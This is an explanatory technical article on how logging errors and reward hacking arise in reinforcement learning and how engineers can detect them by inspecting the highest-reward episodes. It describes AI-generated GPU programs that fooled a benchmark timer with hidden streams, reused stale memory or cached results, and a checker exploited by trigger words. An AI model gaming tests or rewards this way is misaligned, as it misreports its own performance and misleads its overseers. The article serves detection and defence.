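# Inspecting the highest-reward episodes to detect measurement artifacts during reinforcement learning

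## How reinforcement learning turns a logging error into reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use it to teach machines to play games and control robots, and it is now a standard stage in building large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The algorithm relies entirely on the scores, so when an error makes a score too high, training reinforces whatever behaviour triggered the error. One simple defence is to check whether the highest-scoring attempts deserved their scores.

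An *episode* is one complete attempt at a task, from the first input to the final reward, and is also called a trajectory or a rollout. The *policy* is the system under training, seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability. The *logged reward* is the number that the training system records and learns from. It is meant to measure the *true outcome*, which is what happened in the world or the task environment. A *measurement artifact* is a difference between the two caused by how the outcome was recorded. *Reward hacking* is the broader term for gaining reward without doing what the designers intended, whether through an artifact or some other flaw.

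### From the event to the weight update

Suppose a shop trains a sales chatbot on the revenue from each conversation, and a customer pays 10 euros. Errors can enter at every step from payment to reward. At the first step, an employee testing the checkout can create a payment with no customer behind it. Instrumentation, the code in the browser or app, then detects the payment and sends a record. If the customer reloads the confirmation page, that code may send the record again. A data pipeline collects the records, removes duplicates and matches each sale to the conversation that led to it. A faulty match credits one conversation with another's sale, and a faulty filter drops some episodes. Finally, the reward function converts the remaining data into a single number, and a programmer who confuses cents with euros makes a sale look a hundred times too large.

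Finally, the training program uses the number to change the policy's weights, the numerical settings that determine its behaviour. A typical error at this step is a mismatch between the action in the log and the action the system executed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tells engineers to check that the two match. If a filter rewrote the chatbot's message before it reached the customer, the update credits the original message, which the customer never read.

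In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a working system with this layout at Cursor, which makes a code editor. Instrumentation in the editor turns users' reactions into signals, pipelines carry them to the training loop, and Cursor can release a new version of its coding model every five hours. The researchers warn that the model can learn to exploit "each seam in the stack", from data collection to the reward logic.

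Many language models learn from the results of finished tasks instead of users' reactions. A program called a verifier compares an answer with a reference solution, or runs generated code against tests, and typically gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such verifiers and traces their errors to four sources: a wrong reference answer, a fault in extracting the answer from the response, a fault in the checker itself, and access that lets the policy alter the checker. For example, one mathematics checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or larger.

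In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write faster programs for graphics processors (GPUs). The reward was the running time of a reference program divided by that of the new one. The benchmark's timer recorded only the GPU's main stream, or queue of operations. Some of the generated programs did their work in extra streams, so the timer stopped before the work had finished. Of 250 programs, 82 did this, and the logged overall speedup of 18 times was entirely artificial. The reward function calculated the ratio correctly, but from a faulty time measurement.

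The same team also found that identical code gave different times from one run to the next. To reduce this noise, they ran each program for 30 minutes on its own GPU and took a median of averages. Averaging would not have removed the stream error, which skewed the times in the same direction on every run.

### The policy gradient

The step from number to behaviour is short. In the simplest algorithm of the family, REINFORCE, the change to the weights after an action is

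Δθ = η · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights, η is a small step size, R is the logged reward that followed, and π(a | s) is the policy's probability of taking action *a* in situation *s*. The last factor, the gradient, is the direction in which to move the weights to make this action more probable. A positive R moves the weights in that direction, further if R is larger, and a negative R moves them in the opposite direction. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the effect as raising the probability of actions *correlated* with high return. The action need not have caused the reward. The true outcome enters the formula only to the extent that R reflects it.

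If every episode earns a reward between 8 and 12, training on raw rewards pushes up the probability of every action, including the poor ones. Practical algorithms therefore use the *advantage*, which measures how much better an episode did than expected. Older methods train a second network to estimate the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a method that takes less compute, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has since become common for language models. The policy answers the same question several times (64 in the original experiments), and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the same advantage, so the sentence that triggered the logging error gets the same credit as the sentences around it.

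### A sale counted twice

Suppose the chatbot handles eight conversations that start from the same request, and each ends in one sale worth 10. The log records seven of the sales correctly, but the eighth customer's page reloads, and the log shows 20 for that sale.

The mean reward is 90/8 = 11.25. Seven rewards lie 1.25 below it and one lies 8.75 above it, so the variance is (7 × 1.25² + 8.75²)/8 ≈ 10.94 and the standard deviation is about 3.31. The eighth episode's advantage is about +2.65 and each of the others' is about −0.38. All eight conversations had the same true outcome, so with a correct log every advantage would have been zero and the group's rewards would not have changed the policy. Instead, the update moves the policy towards whatever the eighth conversation contained and away from seven that were just as good.

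The size of the error does not affect the advantage. If the eighth reward exceeds the others by *d*, the mean rises by *d*/8, which leaves the eighth episode 7*d*/8 above it and the rest *d*/8 below. The standard deviation is *d*√7/8, so *d* cancels in the division and the eighth episode's advantage is √7 ≈ 2.65. A sale logged twice therefore gets the same reinforcement as one logged a hundred times. So does a sale with a rounding error of one cent, as long as the other seven rewards tie exactly and the small constant that most programs add to the denominator stays negligible. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) derives the same cancellation for a small bonus added to the reward. In groups where every episode had failed, the normalisation scaled the bonus up to full-sized advantages regardless of its coefficient.

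The exact figures depend on how the standard deviation is calculated. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight and gives +2.47 and −0.35. These values still don't depend on *d*. Group size has a larger effect. When the standard deviation divides by G, the number of episodes in the group, a lone outlier gets √(G−1), or about 7.9 in a group of 64.

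Real groups seldom tie, at least where rewards are not simply pass or fail. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, prove that √(G−1) is then a ceiling, which the outlier approaches as its error grows, while the differences among the remaining episodes shrink towards nothing. Change the example so that the seven correct rewards run from 7 to 13 in steps of one, and let the eighth episode again deserve 10:

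| Logged reward of the eighth episode | Its advantage | Advantage of the best correct episode (13) | Advantage of the worst correct episode (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0 | +1.60 | −1.60 |
| 20 (double) | +2.30 | +0.46 | −1.12 |
| 1,000 (hundredfold) | +2.65 | −0.37 | −0.39 |

With the hundredfold error, training pushes down the best correctly logged conversation in the group almost as hard as the worst one. The larger error adds little to the outlier's own reinforcement, but it stops the policy from learning from the real differences among the other seven conversations.

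Not every algorithm divides by the standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object to this step for a different reason, because it gives extra weight to questions on which nearly every answer succeeds or nearly every answer fails. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, only subtracts the mean. In the tied example, the eighth episode then receives +8.75 for a doubled count and +866.25 for a hundredfold one, so the size of the error matters again. Dropping the division keeps a tiny error from counting in full but lets a huge one swamp everything else. Capping rewards before group normalisation does not solve the problem either, because if the other seven episodes tie, any excess left after the cap still gives the eighth an advantage of √7.

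### How a rare error becomes a common one

A double-counted sale matters more in training than in a static report, because training changes how the chatbot sells. If one sale in a thousand counts twice, a quarterly report overstates revenue by 0.1 per cent, and the next one does the same, because the report does not change how anybody sells. In training, the policy produces episodes, rewards are computed from the log, and those rewards are used to update the policy before the next batch. If some habit of the chatbot tends to trigger the double count, such as sending the confirmation link a second time so that customers reopen the page, that habit earns above-average rewards, and both the habit and the double counts become more frequent.

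*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) shows that GRPO behaves much like a standard model of natural selection, with reward in place of fitness. Behaviours that earn above-average reward spread, and the others decline. If each update multiplied the odds of the link-sending habit by 1.1, the habit would need about 24 updates to go from one episode in a thousand to one in a hundred, about 48 more to reach half of all episodes, and another 48 to reach 99 in a hundred. Under the paper's equation for pass-or-fail rewards, growth starts more slowly than this and then accelerates, because the policy can only learn from a behaviour when it turns up in a sample. A habit that occurs in 1 per cent of episodes appears in about 8 per cent of groups of eight episodes, but in 47 per cent of groups of 64.

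That last comparison fits the results in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026). Across 325 training runs on coding problems with known loopholes, exploitation took over earlier when there were more attempts per problem. *SimHack* defines the *onset* of hacking, the point at which exploitation becomes regular, as the first training step at which at least half the episodes exploited the loophole. The starting frequency of exploitation did not determine the onset alone. Some policies that exploited the loophole more often at the start took longer to reach that threshold, and repeated runs of the same recipe had different onsets. A low error rate at the start of training is therefore only weak evidence that the error will not take over later.

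Training amplifies a logging error only if the policy can trigger it. If pages reload at random, the extra credit goes to unrelated conversations, and no single behaviour accumulates it. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that this difference matters more than the error rate, because random errors mostly slow learning down, while errors that depend on something in the response can take it over. In one set of arithmetic experiments that they summarise, a checker wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python", and the trained model ended at 0.6 per cent accuracy, against 85.6 per cent with a clean checker. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3 per cent. The policy did not adopt a trigger that worked only half the time, because it gave too little advantage over answering properly. Rad and colleagues make explicit in their model that a behaviour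 the policy never tries cannot spread.

Inflated reward logs do not always ruin the policy. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on ordinary test suites that let some wrong programs through with training on hardened ones. The leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but hardly changed performance on held-out problems. The paper describes training reward as a record of the reward given out rather than of what was learned. In that case, the inflated reward distorted the team's view of its own progress.

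A model can learn to exploit a logging error without intending to, though engineers often speak as if intent were involved. Jackson and colleagues, for example, write that their model "figured out" one exploit. The update formula has no term for motive, and the policy does not need access to the score. Li and colleagues note, in their GPU work, that in standard algorithms the reward only sets the weight of the update and is never part of the model's input. A chatbot could learn to send every link twice without representing sales, logs or double counting. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes a harmless case of the same mechanism. A small model rewarded only for putting its answers in the right format did so 97 per cent of the time, while its accuracy rose a third as much as that of a model rewarded for correct answers.

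Training teams look for such faults in three ways. They read the episodes with the highest logged rewards to see how the policy earned them. They watch the distribution of rewards for sudden jumps and for an unusual share of episodes at a single value. And they compare the logged reward with a second measurement of the same outcome whose errors have different causes; *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises logging real task metrics separately from the training reward for this purpose. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives a formal reason for wanting such outside evidence. It considers a pass-or-fail verifier that accepts every correct answer and perhaps some wrong ones, and proves that the complete training record, including every prompt, response, score and weight, looks statistically the same whether or not the verifier accepts wrong answers. An engineer who finds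 a chart of that record suspicious is therefore relying on her own expectation of what correct rewards look like.

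## Telling a measurement artifact from a real success

An engineer who finds an unusually high reward in the log needs to know what produced it, because each cause has its own repair. A recording fault needs a better instrument and a badly chosen objective needs a new reward function, while a real success needs no repair at all. For any one episode,

R = T + E

where R is the logged reward, T is the true outcome, expressed as the reward that a faultless recording would have given, and E is the recording error. When the sales log counts a 10-euro sale twice, R is 20, T is 10 and E is 10. When a checker passes a wrong answer, R is 1, T is 0 and E is 1. The episode contains a measurement artifact if E is not zero and the same error would appear again when the same events went through the same recording system.

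An artifact may account for only part of a reward. If a program runs twice as fast as the reference but a faulty timer records a speedup of 20, then T is 2 and E is 18. Correcting the timer removes most of the reward but leaves the real speedup of 2.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, also distinguish true reward from observed reward, and give sensory errors and software bugs as reasons the two differ. In their example, a system prefers a state where a sensor error yields the maximum observed reward, although the true reward there is small.

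### Four tests

Each test below changes one thing. An engineer can run the tests from left to right and stop at the first change that lowers the reward.

| Cause of the high reward | Read the same episode again | Use a correct instrument | Repair the environment | Do the designers want this outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Reward changes | – | – | – |
| Measurement artifact | Reward stays | Reward falls | – | – |
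| Bug in the environment | Reward stays | Reward stays | Reward falls | – |
| Badly chosen objective | Reward stays | Reward stays | Reward stays | No |
| Real success | Reward stays | Reward stays | Reward stays | Yes |

Noise comes first because it is the easiest to rule out. *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) distinguishes two sources of randomness. A stochastic reward is itself drawn at random, whereas a corrupted reward differs from the true one because something disturbed it before the agent received it. Only the disturbance belongs in E, and measuring the same episode again will usually reveal it.

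Li and colleagues, who trained the GPU-programming model CUDA-L1, used a test of this kind. Even after long averaging, they saw occasional large speedups caused by hardware fluctuations. Whenever a program's speedup exceeded 3, or exceeded twice the previous maximum, they timed it again on another GPU of the same type and accepted the result only if the two figures differed by less than 10 per cent. This catches noise but, like averaging, cannot detect the extra-stream error.

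The next test, whether the reward would survive a correct instrument, separates artifacts from everything to their right in the table. Three episodes from one system show where the boundary runs. GenProg repairs faulty software by an evolutionary algorithm, a method that scores a population of candidates, keeps the best and makes variants of them. Such an algorithm favours a scoring error much as reinforcement learning does. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers, describe what happened:

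- In one experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched a set of target files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect marks to that candidate and all its peers. With the files back in place, the marks would collapse, so this was a measurement artifact.
- In another, the researchers limited the processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever. A perfect meter would also have shown almost no processor time. The objective was at fault, because it did not require the program to finish.
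- A third experiment tested whether a sorting program's output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which is never out of order. Again the test measured what its code specified, and the code left out the requirement that the numbers still be there.

A high reward is a real success if the solution passes every test, however odd the method. Babak Hodjat's evolutionary system solved a multiplexer problem, in which a program must forward the right one of several input signals, with fewer rules than the task seemed to need. The experimenters suspected a bug in the scoring, so they ran the program on every possible input, and it was right every time. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the logic engine evaluated them.

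### Three older cases

In 1997, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design control software for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software sets the brake pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Lehman and colleagues report that Feldt expected a long search, but near-perfect controllers appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the algorithm, so he examined the physics simulator. Some controllers braked so violently that the computed force exceeded the largest number the program could store and rolled over to zero, as a five-digit odometer does after 99,999. Zero force implied no stress on the aircraft, cable or pilot, so these controllers received a perfect score.

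With a number format large enough to hold the force, those controllers would have scored very badly, so their high reward was a measurement artifact. However, the simulator was both the environment and the measuring instrument. According to Feldt (1999), it calculated the aircraft's position, speed and deceleration as well as the forces, and the scoring rule turned simulated values into penalties on four criteria. If the false zero also entered the calculation of the aircraft's motion, then the simulated world was wrong too, and the case was partly an environment bug.

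The aircraft's motion could show whether a logged braking force of zero was accurate. The simulator advanced in steps of 62.5 milliseconds. If a 20-tonne aircraft slowed from 70 to 65 metres per second within one step, it decelerated at 80 metres per second squared under a force of 1.6 million newtons, so a logged force of zero would be a recording error. If its speed did not change during that step, the simulator applied no braking force and the log was accurate.

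The Atari game Q\*bert has a clearer environment bug. The player completes a level by hopping between platforms, then moves on to the next. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained networks to play the game with an evolution strategy. One network finished the first level and then kept jumping between platforms, apparently at random. The game did not advance to the next level. Instead, the platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million within the time limit, compared with a previous best of around 24,000.

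The game itself awarded these points, so a perfect record of the score would include them, and only repairing the game would remove them. Lehman and colleagues add that the game's counter goes no higher than 99,999 and rolled over many times. A logger that read only the final screen would therefore have understated the score. That would have been a measurement artifact with a negative E, in addition to the environment bug.

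The same network missed the bug in 22 of 30 evaluation games that differed only in their starting conditions, so the noise test has to reread the stored episode rather than run the policy again. An engineer who replayed the network three times would have had a 39 per cent chance of seeing three low scores, and might have dismissed the score of a million as a fluke.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues found a second strategy in Q\*bert that is harder to classify because the published accounts differ. The player's character jumps off the edge, an enemy follows and dies, and the cycle repeats. They report that the character loses a life each time but gains enough points from the kill to earn it back. If so, every rule worked as programmed, and the fault was rewarding points when the aim was to complete levels. Lehman and colleagues, whose many co-authors include Chrabaszcz, write that the game does not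 register the lost life, which would make this an environment bug as well. The score is the same on either account, so someone would have to check the life counter to tell which is right.

In the third case, both the recording and the game worked properly. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a system that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Instead, the system found a lagoon where it could turn the boat in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the system still scored 20 per cent more than human players on average.

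A perfect target counter would have logged exactly the same points, so E was zero and the objective was at fault. T is the true outcome in terms of the quantity named in the reward function, which here is points. If T were defined as finishing the race instead, the score would count as a measurement error, and so would every other bad objective. The distinction matters for the repair. No improvement to the target counter would have sent the boat to the finish line, but OpenAI thought that a very small amount of human feedback on the boat's episodes might have.

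### The timing fault in CUDA-L1

CUDA-L1 is a useful case because it produced artifacts, real gains and doubtful successes, all with high rewards. Its tasks came from KernelBench, a set of 250 computations, each with a reference program. The false 18-fold speedup from extra streams depended on how a GPU schedules work.

A program that uses a GPU does not wait for each operation to finish. It adds the operation to a stream and carries on. Operations within one stream run in order, but separate streams can run at the same time. To time a piece of work, the evaluator places a marker in a stream before the work and another after it, and the GPU notes the time when it reaches each marker. With one of the exploiting programs, the KernelBench timer went through these steps:

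1. The evaluator placed the start marker in the main stream.
2. It called the generated program, which opened a second stream and queued its heavy computation there. The main stream stayed almost empty.
3. The evaluator placed the end marker in the main stream. Nothing in that stream held the GPU up, so it reached the marker almost immediately and noted the time.
4. The evaluator waited for every stream on the GPU to finish.

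The wait in step 4 let the program finish its output, but the timer had already stopped. Suppose the reference takes 10 milliseconds and the generated program also takes 10, all in the second stream. If the two markers are 0.5 milliseconds apart, the logged speedup is 20, although the true speedup is 1.

The repaired evaluator makes the main stream wait for all the streams that the program opened to finish before it records the end marker. The marker then comes after all the work, the measured time is 10 milliseconds, and the logged speedup falls to 1. Li and colleagues concluded that prompt instructions would not be enough to prevent the exploit and that the timer itself had to change.

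Their published repair code goes through a list of the program's streams, so the timer would still miss any stream not on that list. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that run on another type of AI chip, states more generally that a program gets credit for speed only when the evaluator can validate its output and attribute the measured time to that program.

Extra streams can produce real speedups, which a simpler rule forbidding them would have excluded. Li and colleagues list stream management among the ten most common techniques in their faster programs. Two independent computations of 5 milliseconds each can, at best, finish together in 5 milliseconds instead of 10, and a timer that waits for both correctly records a speedup of 2. With such a timer, nobody has to judge from the code whether a given use of extra streams is legitimate.

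Other faults affected the check on the output. *Kevin* (2025), from another project that trained a model on KernelBench, describes an evaluator that ran the reference program immediately before the generated one, which then reused the same block of memory for its output. A program that computed only part of the answer passed because the rest was still in memory from the reference run. In Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1*, the benchmark's maintainers report an extreme version, in which the generated program did nothing. Its short running time was real, but its output was wrongly marked correct, an error that clearing the memory between the two runs would expose.

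Li and colleagues found a related trick in their runs. Some programs stored each result under the memory address of its input and returned the old result when a new input arrived at the same address. The output was then wrong, but a few of these programs passed because the check tolerated small differences. These are also measurement artifacts, since R records a correct answer where T does not.

Another exploit is closer to the line between an artifact and a real success. Some generated programs finished sooner because they reduced the batch size or other dimensions of the task, so the timer accurately measured a smaller job. This is best classed as a flaw in the environment, because the evaluator allowed the program to change its own task. Running the program at the specified size removes the gain.

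### A 64-fold and a 120-fold speedup

Some of CUDA-L1's extreme rewards were real. In one KernelBench task, for example, the program must multiply a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal, by an ordinary matrix B. The reference program builds the full diagonal matrix and does a standard matrix multiplication. CUDA-L1's version multiplies each row of B by the matching diagonal entry, without building the full matrix.

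A small example shows that the two methods agree. Take the diagonal entries 2 and 3, and let B have the rows (1, 4) and (5, 6). The standard method gives (2, 8) and (15, 18) using eight multiplications, four of them by zero. Multiplying the first row of B by 2 and the second by 3 gives the same result with four multiplications. With N diagonal entries, this shortcut needs N times fewer multiplications. In the benchmark task, N was 4,096 and the measured speedup was 64. The speedup is smaller than the saving in arithmetic, as one would expect when a computer also has to read the data and write the result.

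The 64-fold gain is a real success. The shortcut is an algebraic identity that holds for every input, so it did not pass the correctness check by luck, and the work it saves explains the shorter run time. The size of the gain still depends on the reference, which did the job wastefully. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), which retested programs from seven leading language models, found that reported gains depend heavily on the choice of baseline. A team that wants to know how good the optimiser is should therefore check how good the reference was, even when T and R agree.

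CUDA-L1's largest speedup, about 120-fold, should be checked. In the main text, Li and colleagues attribute it to Task 38, a sequence of operations that begins with a transposed convolution, but their ranking of the best results and their printed code both show Task 83. Task 83 applies a three-dimensional convolution (a weighted sum over neighbouring values) and a normalisation. It then takes the minimum of each value and 0, limits the result to the range 0 to 1, and applies dropout, which sets some values to zero at random and rescales the others.

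The output of this sequence is always zero. The minimum step leaves no value above 0, the range limit then raises everything below 0 to 0, and dropout leaves zeros unchanged. CUDA-L1's program checks whether the lower limit is 0 and, if so, skips the convolution and returns zeros. Li and colleagues knew the output was always zero, since the printed code has a comment explaining it. They present the shortcut as a discovery that human programmers might have missed.

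Li and colleagues also measured how much each part of the program contributed. Skipping the computation gave a 29.2x speedup by itself, and no combination of the other techniques gave any speedup without it. The full 120.9x speedup required all four techniques. One of them was to create the block of zeros during set-up, before the timer started, so part of the gain came from moving work out of the timed interval, although that work was only preparing an empty answer.

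By the tests above, the 120-fold result is best classed as a valid solution to a defective task. It is mainly neither a measurement artifact nor a wrong answer, because most of the time saved was real and the output is right for every ordinary input. The task is defective because it was supposed to represent a heavy computation but needs none, and the fix is to change it or drop it. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) describes a filter that removes KernelBench tasks whose outputs have a standard deviation below 0.01, or vary by less than 0.01 when the input changes. A task that always returns zero meets both conditions for removal.

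Classifying Task 83 as an artifact and excluding it lowers CUDA-L1's headline average speedup from 3.12 over 250 tasks to about 2.65 over the remaining 249. That one task, which has an empty answer, supplied 15 per cent of the summed speedup. Excluding it also lowers the average for the 100 tasks in the benchmark's middle level from 3.55 to about 2.37.

### Size and intention

In these cases, the size of a gain did not show whether it was real. In CUDA-L1, an 18-fold overall speedup was false, a 64-fold speedup was real, and a 120-fold speedup was mostly real but was little evidence of the model's skill. A cut-off low enough to remove the timing exploits would also have removed the diagonal-matrix shortcut. The CoastRunners boat scored only 20 per cent above the human average, which would look like ordinary good play in a chart, but it failed completely at racing. Li and colleagues clipped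 large rewards during training even though the clip applied to legitimate gains as well as false ones.

A high reward is a good reason to inspect an episode. Stanford Scaling Intelligence strongly recommends carefully inspecting any high-scoring output, even after all the automated checks have run. The inspection has to establish how the episode earned its reward. In some cases, even a complete explanation doesn't settle whether the result is a real success or a measurement artifact, because that depends on what the designers wanted.

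Whether a high score counts as a real success can depend on what the designers wanted, as two stories collected by Lehman and colleagues show. In one, researchers searched for fast gaits for a six-legged robot, covering every possible share of time that each foot could touch the ground. They thought that walking with no foot contact was impossible, until a simulated robot flipped over and walked on its elbows. In the other, Peter Krcah wanted simulated creatures that jump, and scored them on how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures grew into tall poles that toppled over and swung that block into the air. Both measures were accurate, and both designs satisfied them literally. Lehman and colleagues count the elbow-walker as a valid solution and the toppling pole as a cheat, because the first team wanted unusual gaits and Krcah wanted jumps.

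Sometimes the designers have not decided what counts as a success. In another experiment, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper so it could not open or close, then searched for ways to move a small box. The arm hit the box in a way that forced the gripper's fingers apart, then carried it. This was an impressive success if the disabled gripper stood for damage that the robot should overcome, but a violation of the rules if it was a condition of the experiment.

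The same problem arises with GPU programs. According to *KernelBench-Verified*, 28 per cent of the programs written by the best model it tested increased peak memory use. A reward for speed alone counts a fast program as a full success even if it uses much more memory, however accurate the timing. Whether the program is a real success depends on how much memory its eventual users can spare. An engineer can settle questions about noise, instruments and environment by experiment, but whoever set the task needs to decide how much extra memory is acceptable, preferably in writing before training starts.

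## Why measurement errors gather among the highest rewards

Reward size is a good guide to which episodes to read, although it does not show whether the policy earned the reward. An error that raises an episode's reward also raises its rank, so upward errors are overrepresented among the highest rewards, even if errors average zero across the log. How overrepresented they are depends on how the errors compare with the real differences between episodes. The concentration is several hundredfold under some reward schemes and almost absent under others.

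### The expected error at a given reward

Suppose every logged reward R is slightly wrong, so that R = T + E, where T is the episode's true outcome and E is a small error. Assume that T and E each follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and that the errors average zero. Assume also that T and E are independent, so knowing the true outcome doesn't help predict the error. Let m be the mean reward.

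An engineer sees a reward r and wants to know how much of it is error. If the error was e, the true outcome must have been r − e, and the probability density of that combination is proportional to

exp(−e² / (2 var E)) · exp(−(r − e − m)² / (2 var T))

A large e makes the left-hand factor small. A small e makes the right-hand factor small, because it requires an unusually good true outcome. The product peaks where the two effects balance:

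e / var E = (r − m − e) / var T

Multiplying two normal curves gives another normal curve, whose peak is also its mean. Solving for e therefore gives the average error among all episodes with reward r:

expected error = (var E / (var T + var E)) · (r − m)

Suppose the sales chatbot earns 10 euros per conversation on average, and true revenue has a standard deviation of 3 euros. Recording errors average zero over the whole log and have a standard deviation of 1 euro, so they account for one tenth of the variance in logged revenue. A conversation logged at 20 euros is 10 above the mean, so its expected error is 1 euro and its expected true revenue is 19. If the errors also had a standard deviation of 3 euros, the expected error would be 5.

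*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for the expected true reward at a given observed reward. Under the formula's assumptions, a higher observed reward always means a better true outcome on average. The episodes with the highest observed rewards have, on average, both the largest errors and the best true outcomes.

Decision analysts call the same effect the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than the estimate, even when each estimate is unbiased. If three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be too high by 0.85 on average. The average overestimate rises to about 2.0 with 30 options and about 3.2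 with 1,000, a plausible number of episodes in a training batch.

Real differences between the options weaken the curse, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. In 2007 they published a correction for an error in their simulation. When neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation of the estimation error, the corrected expected disappointment is 0.54, up from 0.22. At three standard deviations, it is 0.07, up from zero.

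Smith and Winkler recommend pulling each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. In the normal model, this means multiplying each reward's distance from the mean by var T / (var T + var E). The adjustment gives a realistic estimate of how good the top episodes are, but it does little for training. It shrinks every distance by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same, and GRPO cancels the factor when it divides by the standard deviation. The adjustment also doesn't identify which episodes contain the errors, so someone still has to find them.

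Measuring the highest-reward conversations again reveals regression to the mean. If the mean is 10, true revenue and error vary equally, and the error is independent each time, conversations first logged at 20 will average 15 on the second measurement. Rewards inflated by an artifact don't fall this way, because the same error recurs on every measurement.

### A rare artifact with a large reward

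Most artifacts affect a few episodes badly rather than every episode slightly, so a mixture of two groups is a better model. Call an episode honest if its reward contains no artifact. Let honest rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let one episode in a thousand contain an artifact that moves the mean to 4. In a log of 100,000 episodes, the expected numbers are:

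| Logged reward | Honest episodes | Artifacts | Share of artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 99,900 | 100 | 0.1% |
| Above 1 | 15,850 | 100 | 0.6% |
| Above 2 | 2,273 | 98 | 4% |
| Above 3 | 135 | 84 | 38% |
| Above 4 | 3 | 50 | 94% |

Ten episodes chosen at random from the whole log have about a 1 per cent chance of including an artifact (1 − 0.999¹⁰), compared with about 99 per cent for ten chosen at random from those with rewards above 3 (1 − 0.616¹⁰). An engineer would need to read about 4,800 random episodes from the whole log to have the same 99 per cent chance. This comparison assumes that she recognises an artifact when she reads one.

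Reading only the top fraction s of the log by reward can raise the share of artifacts by a factor of at most 1/s, which it reaches only if that fraction contains every artifact. In the example, 0.22 per cent of episodes have rewards above 3, so the maximum factor is about 457. The actual factor is 384, because 16 of the 100 artifacts have rewards of 3 or less.

### What the rewards alone leave open

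The 38 per cent figure depends on knowing which episodes belong to which group. If the 100 unusual episodes were breakthroughs instead of artifacts, the log would contain the same numbers.

To formalize this ambiguity, Everitt and colleagues start with a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task, which specifies states, actions, rules for moving between states, and a reward for each state. They add a corruption function that converts the true reward in each state into the observed reward, which is the only reward the policy receives.

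In any task with rewards from 0 to 1, we can replace every true reward x with 1 − x, so that the best states become the worst, and change the corruption function so that the observed rewards stay the same. A policy then behaves identically in both tasks, but its true rewards in the two tasks add up to 1 per step, so it cannot do well in both. Everitt and colleagues conclude that, if the corruption function could be any function, every policy's worst-case shortfall is at least half of the largest shortfall any policy could suffer.

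Even rare errors can mislead an agent. Everitt and colleagues construct tasks in which at most two states have corrupt rewards and good states are plentiful. In these tasks, an agent that knows some rewards may be corrupt and tries to infer the true ones can still settle permanently in a state with the lowest true reward. Its only evidence about that state is the reward it observes there.

The true rewards can become learnable when a state's reward is also visible from other states. Suppose two states have observed rewards of 0 and 1, and at most one state is corrupt. If each reward is visible only from its own state, the true rewards could be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1. If each reward is visible from both states, and both give 0 for the first and 1 for the second, the true rewards must be 0 and 1, because any other pair would require both states to be corrupt. More generally, if at most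 q states are corrupt, the true rewards are learnable when each is visible either from a state known not to be corrupt or from more than 2q states, in which case the majority reading must be correct.

Reading an episode can provide this second view. If the customer mentions reloading the page, the transcript gives the engineer evidence about a 20-euro sale that is independent of the sales counter. The reward ranking only helps the engineer choose which episodes to read.

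### A crowded top

The mixture example worked because only 135 honest episodes in 100,000 had rewards above 3. With pass-or-fail rewards, many more honest episodes can share the highest reward. Suppose 40 per cent of episodes pass honestly and another 0.1 per cent pass falsely. False passes then make up only 0.1/40.1, or about 0.25 per cent, of all passes. The engineer must read about 1,200 passes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a false one. That is fewer than the roughly 3,000 episodes needed when reading at random, but still far too many for a person to read.

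False passes are easier to find on difficult problems because genuine passes are rarer there. If the genuine pass rate is 1 per cent and the false pass rate is still 0.1 per cent, one pass in 11 is false, and reading 32 passes gives a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one false pass. If the genuine pass rate is also 0.1 per cent, half the passes are false and reading five is enough. False passes on difficult problems also have more influence on training. In a GRPO group of eight, a false pass has an advantage of 2.65 when the other seven attempts fail, but an advantage of 1 when three of the others are genuine passes and four fail.

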